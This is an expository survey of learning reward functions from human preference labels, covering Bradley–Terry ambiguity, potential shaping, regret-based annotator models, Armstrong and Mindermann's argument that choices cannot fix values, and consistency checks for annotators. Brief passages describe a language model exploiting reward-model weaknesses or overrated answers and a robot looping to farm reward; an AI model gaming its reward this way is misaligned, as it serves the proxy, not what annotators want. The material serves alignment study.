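Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose A, B and C are answers to a prompt about treating a burn, and F and G are answers to a second prompt that asks for a limerick. The annotator picks F over G with probability 0.731. Scores of 1 and 0 for F and G fit, and so do scores of 51 and 50, whatever the scores of A, B and C. If a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x fits the labels, so does r(x, y) + b(x), where b(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. More labels of this kind don't determine b(x), and neither does assuming that rewards vary smoothly across prompts, because b(x) can vary smoothly too.

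None of this matters to a developer who generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues point out that such a developer doesn't even need the gaps between rewards, since any transformation that preserves their order will select the same answer. They suggest training an ordinary classifier to tell winning answers from losing ones and using its output as the reward.

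C(x) also has no effect on a language model trained on the scores. If the optimiser fully solves the usual penalised objective, the trained model's probability for each answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling cancels any constant added to the rewards of all answers to a prompt. The unit of reward still affects the result. If A and B start out equally likely and τ is 1, rewards of 3, 2 and 0 make A about 2.7 times as likely as B, while rewards of 6, 4 and 0 make it 7.4 times as likely. Doubling the rewards is equivalent to halving τ, so a developer who tunes τ by looking at the results can compensate without knowing the annotator's true scale.

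The free constants cause problems when a developer compares scores across prompts. Suppose the developer sends every answer that scores below 1.5 to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees both limericks, along with the worst piece of advice about burns, if the limericks score 1 and 0, but sees neither limerick if they score 51 and 50. The two reward models predict the annotator's labels equally well. The same problem arises when a developer averages scores by topic to find where a chatbot performs worst.

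*Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes a related problem with ensembles, in which developers train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the lowest. This is meant to make it harder for a language model to exploit the weaknesses of any one reward model. But if one reward model scores three answers to a prompt 3, 2 and 0, and another scores them 103, 102 and 100, the lowest score always comes from the first, and the second has no influence. The paper proposes adding a small penalty during training on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. This pulls the average score for every prompt towards zero, which makes the reward models comparable with each other. Scores still can't be compared across prompts, because the scores for two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another both end up centred on zero.

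A more direct remedy is to ask annotators to compare answers to different prompts, which would connect the graph. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward, and annotators make fewer errors when the difference is large. They calculate that if two answers to a prompt come from the same language model and their rewards follow a bell curve, annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly when the spread of rewards matches the annotator's noise, and about 84.3% when the variance of the rewards is ten times as large. The calculation assumes that each annotator places every answer to every prompt on a single scale, but it is less clear what "better" means when an annotator compares a limerick with advice about a burn.

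### Rewards for sequences of actions

Annotators also compare behaviour over many steps, as in two recordings of a robot. The standard approach keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward of an answer with the sum of the rewards for every step. This introduces a new ambiguity, because different rewards for individual steps can produce the same total.

Suppose a robot carries a parcel from a hall through a corridor to an office, and earns 10 on entering the office. Suppose instead that it earns 4 for entering the corridor from the hall, loses 4 if it goes back, and earns 6 for entering the office. A complete delivery is worth 10 either way, and the robot can't gain reward by going in and out of the corridor. Someone who compared only complete deliveries could not tell whether the robot's owner cared about the corridor.

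This is an example of potential shaping. One gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less, and final states have a potential of zero. In the example, γ is 1, the corridor has a potential of 4 and the other rooms have 0. The robot gains the potential of each state when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so the intermediate potentials cancel over a sequence. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment.

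Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to the reward remain possible after unlimited data from several sources. For a fixed environment, with the amount of noise already known, some of their main results are:

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The actions of someone who always acts optimally, and uses every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
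| The actions of someone who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, in a standard mathematical form | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and any change to steps that can never be reached |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Changes to impossible steps |
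| Noiseless comparisons of fragments of any length | Changes of scale, changes to impossible steps and, in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |

Comparisons of fragments can show how much a single step is worth. An annotator who compares the single step into the corridor with a fragment in which nothing happens will pick the step 98% of the time if it is worth 4 and half the time if it is worth nothing. The empty fragment also removes the free constant, because its reward is zero. Developers who compare answers to prompts, or only recordings of equal length, have no such reference point. If the amount of noise is unknown, the choices don't determine the scale of the rewards either.

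Almost any of these sources is enough to find the best behaviour in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues identify noiseless comparisons as the exception, because these comparisons don't reveal how large the rewards are, which can matter when actions have uncertain results.

### When the environment changes

Moving reward between an action's possible outcomes can cause much more trouble than potential shaping. Suppose a person in a building presses a button that opens the left or right door with equal probability. They may value the left door at 10 and the right at 0, both at 5, or the left at 0 and the right at 10. Pressing the button is worth 5 on average in each case, so the person behaves identically. In another building, a similar button opens the left door 90% of the time and the right door otherwise. Pressing it is worth 9, 5 or 1, depending on the person's values, and their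 behaviour in the first building doesn't show which.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen simultaneously in all the situations where an action's consequences have changed. Whatever average reward we choose for the action in each situation, some reward function gives exactly those averages in the new environment and still fits the behaviour in the old one perfectly. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. Observing the same person in several environments would narrow the possibilities, but demonstrations from a single environment offer no guarantee for another, even if the differences between them are small.

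Comparisons of recordings work better, because the annotator sees which door opened and can judge that outcome. Potential shaping doesn't cause a problem either, since it preserves the optimal behaviour in the new building too. But the comparisons can't determine the reward for something that was impossible when the annotator made them. If the new building has a third door, the developer has no evidence about its value, and the model's score for it will depend on how the model happens to generalise.

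### If annotators judge by regret

So far the annotator has added up the rewards in each recording. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people are more likely to judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a recording is

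V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V(s) is the total future reward that someone acting optimally from state s would receive. A recording in which every action is optimal has a regret of zero. The probability of choosing one recording over another has the same form as in the Bradley–Terry model, with regret (counted negatively) in place of the summed reward.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its destination in a long corridor, and each step has a reward of −1 until it arrives. In the first recording it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the second it takes two steps away. The rewards in each recording sum to −2, so an annotator who compared these sums would choose each recording half the time. The first recording has a regret of −5 + 2 + 3 = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 + 2 + 7 = 4, so an annotator who compared regrets would choose the first about 98% of the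 time.

A developer who sees only the 98% and assumes that the annotator adds up rewards must conclude that the first recording is worth 4 more than the second. The reward might be 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away, or it might be 2 for a step towards and 0 for a step away. Recordings of equal length can't distinguish these two rewards, but a robot trained on the second would do best to step back and forth forever, collecting 2 for each step towards the destination. The developer's assumption also rules out the true reward, which is −1 for every step. If the developer instead assumes that the annotator judges by regret, the true reward fits the 98% and the second reward does not.

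Knox and colleagues compare the two assumptions using their own definition of identifiability. They suppose that an annotator who follows some model exactly has provided unlimited labels for every possible pair of recordings of a given length. The model is identifiable if every combination of reward and discount rate that best fits these labels has the same set of optimal policies as the true combination. This is weaker than determining the reward uniquely, because two rewards count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in the given environment.

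Their first theorem is that the regret model is identifiable, with or without noise. Recordings containing only optimal actions have zero regret, and all others have more. The optimal recordings therefore win more than half of their comparisons with any of the others, and tie with each other. An observer with enough labels can identify them and learn which actions are optimal in each state.

Their second theorem is that the summed-reward model is not identifiable in general without noise. One proof uses a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. An annotator who adds up rewards without error ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss in both cases, so the labels are the same. With Bradley–Terry noise, enough comparisons would distinguish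 the two prizes, but only through very rare errors. The annotator would pick the safe outcome over the win about 17 times in a million if the prize were 11, and about 123 times if it were 9.

Noise doesn't solve the summed-reward model's problem in the corridor, where adding a constant to every step's reward can change whether the robot should finish. It also doesn't reveal the discount rate when each recording contains a single step. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known language-model applications use single-step comparisons. The missing discount rate makes no difference if the conversation ends with the answer, but it could matter if a developer used the scores to plan several turns ahead.

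These theorems show which way of judging would be more useful to a developer, but people may not judge that way. To find out how they do judge, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short recordings. After removing subjects who had misunderstood the game or who preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

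The average loss on held-back choices was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the subject's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model. The improvement was modest, and neither model predicted individual choices well. The difference was more noticeable when the researchers trained the van on the inferred rewards. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often, but with larger samples both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

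The experiment could separate the two models because the researchers had set the rewards. Usually nobody knows the rewards, and then the labels can't show which model is right. As Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, someone who judges by regret makes exactly the same choices as someone who adds up a different reward, which penalises each action by how far it falls short of the best one. In the corridor, this reward is 0 for steps towards the destination and −2 for steps away. A developer could fit either model to the labels equally well, but would draw different conclusions about what the annotator wanted depending on which model they chose.

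Marklund and Van Roy also object that regret reveals a person's goals only if that person understands the environment. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the left edge will reappear on the right. They will prefer recordings in which the robot heads left. A developer who knows the true layout, and assumes the person knows it too, will conclude that the person values the left side of the grid.

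An alternative is to assume that the annotator adds the rewards in a recording to their own estimate, which may be wrong, of what will follow. The developer fits the rewards and the estimates together, so that the mistaken belief ends up in the estimates. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, this method recovered the same reward from two artificial annotators who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards took roughly 15,000 comparisons, even though the simulated annotators followed the assumed model exactly. The method also works if annotators only add up rewards, since the estimates can all be zero, but it fails if they judge by regret and have false beliefs.

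For complete answers to a single prompt, regret and summed reward lead to the same choices, because an answer's regret is the reward of the best possible answer minus its own, and the best possible answer is the same for both sides of the comparison. Across prompts, the two can lead to different choices. An annotator who judged by regret would compare each answer with the best possible answer to its own prompt, and so would be equally likely to choose a perfect limerick or perfect advice about a burn. Adding 50 to the reward of every limerick would not change those odds. This annotator's comparisons across prompts would therefore connect all the answers on the graph but still leave the reward level of each prompt unknown.

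## Why the same choices can fit opposite values

An annotator who judges by regret can make the same choices as one who adds up a different reward, so a developer who assumes the wrong annotator model can misread what the annotator wants. These are only two possible models, both fairly sensible, and nobody has a complete account of how people turn their values into choices. If a developer allows any annotator model at all, the labels don't rule out any values, including the opposite of the ones the annotator holds.

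### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p. The planner is a rule that takes a reward function and returns behaviour. It covers everything between what someone values and what they do, such as beliefs, reasoning, habits and slips, so it is an annotator model in the most general sense.

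An annotator's behaviour π is a complete list of their picks, one for every pair of answers they could see. If they might pick differently on seeing a pair again, the list can have a separate entry for each showing. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole list, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. The observer's task is to split the behaviour into a planner p and a reward function R. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

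Whatever the observed behaviour π, every reward function R forms a compatible pair with some planner. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it means that even a complete list of an annotator's choices puts no restriction on R. The list does restrict the planner slightly, because it rules out any planner that could not produce those choices under any reward function.

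Some ambiguity remains even when the annotator model is known, but it is often harmless, such as whether 100 has been added to every reward, or it shrinks when the developer observes the same person in more environments. More environments don't necessarily reduce the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the annotator model, because a planner can return any behaviour in all of them.

Working with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. To calculate how likely the labels are if the annotator has reward function R, a developer must average over the planners the annotator might have, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. The developer can't get those weights from the labels, and more labels won't change the relative odds of two explanations that predict the labels equally well.

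### Explanations that always fit

Some compatible pairs are very easy to construct. Suppose an annotator picks "Sydney" over "Canberra".

The indifferent planner returns the annotator's picks whatever the reward function is, so it fits the choices even if the reward is zero everywhere. If this explanation were right, the annotator wouldn't care which answer anyone gave, and would have clicked "Sydney" out of habit.

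The greedy planner picks whichever option has the higher immediate reward. If the reward function R gives 1 to everything the annotator picks and 0 to everything they reject, the planner makes the same picks as the annotator. On this reading, the annotator values only making exactly the picks they make, and they never make a mistake.

The anti-greedy planner picks whichever option has the lower reward. If R gives −1 to everything the annotator picks and 0 to everything they reject, this planner also makes the annotator's picks. That would mean the annotator wanted to click "Canberra" but chose against their own preference, there and in every other pair.

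Armstrong and Mindermann call these explanations degenerate, and nobody would seriously use them to explain a person's choices. But ordinary reward modelling, like the greedy explanation, combines a very simple planner (the Bradley–Terry model) with a reward that has to account for everything else. If annotators favour long answers because they are too tired to check them, the reward model will score long answers higher.

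Even a sensible explanation has an opposite that fits equally well. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If someone with values R and planner p would make the recorded choices, someone with the opposite values, −R, and the planner −p would make them too. In the formula for noisy choice, an annotator picks a confident wrong answer over the true one 70% of the time if the wrong answer's reward is 0.85 higher and the annotator's reliability, β, is 1. The rate is the same if the true answer's reward is 0.85 higher and β is −1. Developers rule out negative values of β before they look at any labels.

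The opposite explanation can also be reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only two particular cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently, as if he holds them. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose if she calls. Her reward functions in the two explanations are exact opposites for this hand.

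The annotator who picks confident wrong answers in 70% of pairs could similarly have any of these values:

| What the annotator values | How they come to make these picks | What they would want from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | They prefer the more assured answer, with some random variation | Assured answers |
| Accuracy | They know the right answer in 30% of pairs, and trust the more confident answer in the rest | Correct answers |
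| Inaccuracy | They have the same beliefs as the annotator who values accuracy, but have misread the form and think that a click rejects an answer | Wrong answers |

A developer could try to distinguish these possibilities by showing the annotator a reference page before each choice. An annotator who valued accuracy would switch to the correct answers, and one who valued confidence probably wouldn't. But the annotator who valued inaccuracy would also switch, because the page would change which answer they believed was correct, and they would still think that clicking an answer rejected it. The developer could then explain how the form works, but if the clicks stayed the same, the annotator might have misunderstood the explanation. An interview wouldn't identify the annotator's values either, because what the annotator says is also behaviour, and different planners could explain it with different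 values.

Most people would rightly dismiss the story about inaccuracy long before this point. They might say it is needlessly complicated.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. This is called Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has five steps:

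1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function produces a program for the behaviour. The behaviour is therefore at most slightly more complex than the pair.
2. Take a program for the behaviour. A few more short instructions produce any of the three degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, the instructions are to ignore the reward function, do whatever this program does, and set every reward to zero.
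3. It follows that each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
4. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function also takes only a short instruction, so a sensible pair and its opposite have similar complexity.
5. The sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one.

For example, suppose the simplest compatible pair needs 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions need 200. Then every degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. If step 5 is also right and the sensible pair needs 1,050,000 bits, someone who prefers shorter programs will choose a degenerate pair.

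The length of a program depends on the programming language. In an invented language, the single character "0" could stand for the sensible pair while every other pair needs an extremely long program. Complexities in two languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that length can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove steps 1 to 4 only for "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions add at most c bits, and they leave it to intuition how small c has to be. This doesn't seem like a serious weakness. In ordinary languages the instructions are short, since finding the option with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison. Someone who chose a language that gave the sensible pair a special short name would already have decided which pair was sensible.

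Step 5 is much less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture, and couldn't easily prove it because they have no formal definition of a sensible pair. They call a pair "reasonable" if it matches human judgements about rationality, and they argue that these judgements contain a lot of information that is not in the behaviour. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each offer was a mistake, while the indifferent and greedy explanations imply that nobody ever makes mistakes. People also disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in another study sometimes changed their minds about which answer was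 rational after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values without finding one.

These are reasons to think that the sensible pair is complex, but step 5 requires it to be more complex than the simplest way of producing the behaviour, which may be very complex too. If people's picks come from desires, beliefs and biases inside their heads, the shortest program for the picks might work by describing them. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program plus the extra instructions, so they would be slightly longer than the sensible pair. A slight difference can matter because, in the usual version of this approach, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, so a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely.

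Physics has degenerate explanations too. We could describe the history of the universe as empty initial conditions plus a law that lists every event. We can still prefer simple theories in physics, because we expect a few general laws to give a shorter description than that list. So the existence of degenerate explanations for human behaviour doesn't by itself show that simplicity fails, and the argument depends on step 5.

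Still, the shortest program for someone's behaviour is unlikely to divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. It might contain memories, habits, moods and a wish to look good, and someone would have to decide which of these were part of the person's values. The reversed pair is also a problem even if step 5 is false. Simplicity might favour the sensible pair over its opposite by a few bits, but this could depend on an arbitrary detail, such as whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the largest number in a list but not the smallest.

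Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent explanation, which takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours a reward of zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex still allows an explanation that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the others.

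### What the ambiguity can cost

Suppose a developer has to build a chatbot without being able to rule out any values. The chatbot will answer 100 questions, and the annotators may value each correct answer at 1 and each wrong answer at 0, or the reverse. If it answers k questions correctly, it scores k in the first case and 100 − k in the second. These scores add up to 100, so one of them must be 50 or less. In that case the chatbot falls at least 50 points short of the best possible score, which is at least half the largest possible shortfall of 100.

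Tom Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They consider systems that receive a distorted version of the true reward, and define a system's regret as how much less true reward it gets than the best possible system. If any distortion is possible, every system's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret of any system. The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite, as in the example. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating a person's behaviour as a distorted version of what they would do if they pursued their values perfectly.

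The bound describes the worst case, not the expected shortfall. If a developer is 99% sure that the annotators value correct answers and builds a chatbot that always answers correctly, its expected shortfall is 1 out of 100. That is a good decision, but the developer can't get that confidence from the labels alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that we can't infer what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. The comparison needs some care, because "this annotator values accuracy" looks like a statement about what is. For instance, Alice's brain may contain the answer to whether she wants money or Bob's affection. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we could tell by looking at how she reached her decision, particularly whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but we would still have to know what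 the signals in her brain stood for. Hume's gap is clearest when a developer calls a choice a mistake, meaning that the annotator should have chosen differently by the annotator's own standards, because we can't read those standards off a record of choices.

### The easy goal inference problem

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by imagining an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer's task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes the difficulty of collecting and processing data, and he considers it wide open.

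For an annotator, the table would contain their pick for every pair of answers when fresh and when tired, before and after reading a source, and with every wording of the question. It would also contain everything they would say if asked to explain themselves. A developer with this table could predict every label, so they would not need a more accurate model of the annotator.

Christiano's main point is that accuracy is the wrong standard for a system meant to outperform the person it learned from. A perfectly accurate model of an expert only lets us imitate the expert. Improving on the expert also requires a model of their mistakes, to determine which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. Developers who disagree about whether "Sydney" was a preference or a mistake could predict the same choices and still build chatbots that give different answers.

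Christiano also thinks that a model of human mistakes would be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour. Existing models mostly treat people as rational with some random noise, but people's decisions come from a messy collection of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled answer to the question of what the brain optimises might well be reproductive success, which isn't what a developer wants to know. He suspects that better cognitive science might only show that the question wasn't well defined.

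He makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. We can infer where a driver is trying to go, for instance, but he doubts the same approach would work for designing a city. Many labelling tasks are narrow in this sense. When annotators compare two short summaries of an article they have just read, we can probably assume that they usually pick the summary they think is better. That assumption is less safe when they compare two long legal arguments that they can't check.

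A developer could avoid having to model the annotator's mistakes by looking up in the table what the annotator would pick after reading the sources and thinking at length. But someone would have to decide that those entries count for more than the others.

### How people read one another

People infer each other's values all the time and often agree about them. If a world chess champion wins a public match for a large prize, nobody thinks he was trying to lose and won by mistake.

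Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result applies to people as much as to machines. People who agree about someone's values must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation or from a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The post *Normative assumptions* gives regret as an example. If someone feels that they should have acted differently, we usually infer that they made a mistake, not that they enjoy feeling regret. Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to discount choices made without processing the available information is also a normative assumption.

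These assumptions needn't be arbitrary, because observers have brains much like the annotator's and can ask what would lead them to make the same pick themselves. This assumes that observer and annotator are alike in the relevant ways and that the observer knows the circumstances. A parent who beats a young child at chess may well have been trying to lose, although the moves alone might look like the champion's. Developers often know very little about the circumstances of a click, and may live in a different country from the annotator who made it.

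People may also find it hard to state their assumptions. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, the post's author agrees with a critic that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences, but thinks both are possible.

Developers make some of these assumptions when they decide what annotators' judgements are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' judgements, those who provide independent evidence about some fact, and those who have authority over what the system should do. Coyne points out that developers rarely say which role they intend. Suppose an annotator picks a blunt reply to a frightened patient over the gentler one the designers would have chosen. If the annotator's job is to extend the designers' judgement, the pick is a mistake. If the annotator has authority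 over the matter, the designers' disagreement doesn't make the pick a mistake. If the pick is evidence, its weight depends on how much the annotator knows about what helps frightened patients.

### Restricting the planners

A developer can also learn something about annotators' values by ruling out most planners in advance. The Bradley–Terry model allows only one planner, but weaker restrictions can help too.

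*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The only assumption is that the viewer's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, where the viewer faces the same choice many times, an observer can do nearly as well by guessing that the viewer's most recent choice is their favourite. If the viewer's total regret after T choices is at most √T, the observer's is at most √T + 1, or about 0.01 per choice when T is 10,000.

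This restriction excludes the anti-greedy planner, because someone who always chose the worst option would never improve. But the observer learns only which option is best, and no method is guaranteed to recover how much the viewer values the others. Recovering those values requires a stronger assumption, such as that the viewer's choices eventually follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known amount of noise.

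The viewer makes better choices over time because they find out how much they enjoyed each film. Annotators usually get no such feedback. Someone who picks "Sydney" a thousand times may never learn that it was wrong, so there is no reason to expect their picks to move closer to what they value.

Everitt and colleagues' work on distorted rewards suggests that assuming annotators rarely make mistakes isn't enough without specifying which mistakes they make. In one of their examples, at most two of a hundred uncertain situations have a distorted reward. A system that weighs up all the possibilities can still lose 99% of the available reward, because it can't identify the distorted situations, and the one that looks best may be among them. A language model trained to maximise a reward model's scores has a similar problem, because training will push it towards whichever answers the annotators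 most overrated.

Any simple planner will also be wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology. How much the errors matter depends on their kind. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a model of people as perfectly optimal isn't robust to any error, while a model of noisy choice can still identify the best behaviour despite many kinds of error. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

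When annotators compare two answers and pick the better one more than half the time, the Bradley–Terry model will rank the answers correctly, even if the true relationship between reward and choice differs from the one the model assumes. But if a common misconception lowers that rate from 51% to 49%, the ranking reverses.

In simulations with artificial people, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that some irrational habits made rewards easier to infer if the program knew about the habits, as random errors do in the Bradley–Terry model. Wrongly assuming that people were rational apart from random errors did far more harm than the habits themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes they can see both concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

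Developers can try to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. Skalse and Abate describe Armstrong and Mindermann's result as being about learning the planner and the reward function together, from a single source of data, while favoring the pair that is simplest overall. A developer can avoid those conditions by studying annotators' errors on tasks where the right answer is known, but must then assume that annotators make the same errors on other tasks. Developers can also model which features annotators notice, if they assume how annotators would have valued the features they missed.

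### Borrowing assumptions from a language model

Language models learn from text that includes many explanations of why people acted as they did. A model trained on such text may be able to infer that the chess champion wanted to win and that the parent perhaps didn't. Developers could use the model to supply the normative assumptions that the labels lack, for instance by asking it which picks were probably mistakes.

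Some evidence suggests that language models know a good deal about what people choose. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared choices between descriptions of whole lives, which differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choices better than another person's choices did. But people can choose between life stories for reasons they wouldn't endorse, so predicting their choices doesn't show that the model can separate mistakes from values.

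Ordinary reward modelling makes little use of whatever the pretrained language model has learned about mistakes, because an annotator who picks "Sydney" out of ignorance affects training in the same way as one who picks it out of a preference for confident answers.

Asking a language model to interpret the picks would at least introduce a distinction between preferences and mistakes. But the developer would have to assume that the people who wrote the training text generally explained behaviour correctly, and that their explanations apply to these particular annotators. The model's classifications may also not be independent of the labels. Companies train chatbots on annotators' comparisons, and if those annotators were too easily impressed by confidence, a chatbot may have learned to treat confidence as a sign of quality. It could then classify a pick of "Sydney" as a sound preference because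 earlier annotators had made the same mistake.

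## Checking whether labels express stable preferences

In most of the explanations considered so far, the annotator preferred something, even if ignorance or error kept the preference from showing in the label. But an annotator who has to score a chatbot's greeting out of 100 will enter a number whether or not they have a view of it, and that number goes into the dataset with the rest. Before fitting a model, a developer can look for such labels by asking annotators some questions more than once.

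### Answers without settled opinions

Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. This suggested that many of them had no opinion to measure. People give such answers, which researchers call non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers can change greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

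Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that some labels are non-attitudes and that others are what psychologists call constructed preferences. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a complete ranking of options, and instead put a judgement together when someone asks, using whatever considerations come to mind. This would explain why people sometimes choose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they rejected, and why they react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

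An annotator comparing a blunt and a gentle reply to a frightened patient might think mainly about accuracy on Monday and kindness on Thursday. The annotator cares about both, so each label contains some information about their values, but neither reliably predicts what they would choose next week. A label from an annotator who has no real opinion on the question, known as a non-attitude, contains no such information. The two cases can look identical in the data, since in both the answers vary from one occasion to the next.

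### Four checks and what they miss

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four kinds of check:

| Check | What the developer changes | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item | Only the time | Answers that vary for no visible reason | A fixed habit, or an answer the annotator remembers |
| Reword it | The phrasing | Answers that depend on particular words | A shared misunderstanding of both versions |
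| Reverse the order | The positions of the two answers | Choices that depend on position | A habit that follows the answer, such as picking the longer one |
| Compare related items | The case, but not the value at stake | The lack of a coherent position | A coherent position on the wrong question |

For comparisons, the simplest measure is the share of repeated pairs that the annotator decides the same way both times. Someone who clicks at random scores about 50%. But an annotator with perfectly stable rewards can also score badly. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model and pick one answer with probability p each time, their two picks match with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.7, that is only 58%. A low score may therefore mean the pairs were close calls.

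Repeating pairs can still help explain why the annotator picks confident wrong answers in 70% of pairs. If they like confidence but vary at random, their two picks on a repeated pair will match 58% of the time. If they know the right answer in 30% of pairs and trust the confident answer in the rest, they will repeat nearly every pick. Someone who wanted wrong answers and had misread the form would also repeat nearly every pick, so repetition can't distinguish between these last two explanations.

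An annotator who always clicks on the left will pass an ordinary repeat check, so it is worth reversing the order of the options when a comparison is repeated. The annotator may not be aware of the habit. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. Participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice.

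For a basic repeat check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that each annotator sees 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The check would usually expose someone who clicks at random, but it won't rank annotators precisely. If an annotator makes the same choice on 16 of 20 repeats, their long-run consistency rate could be from roughly 58% to 92%.

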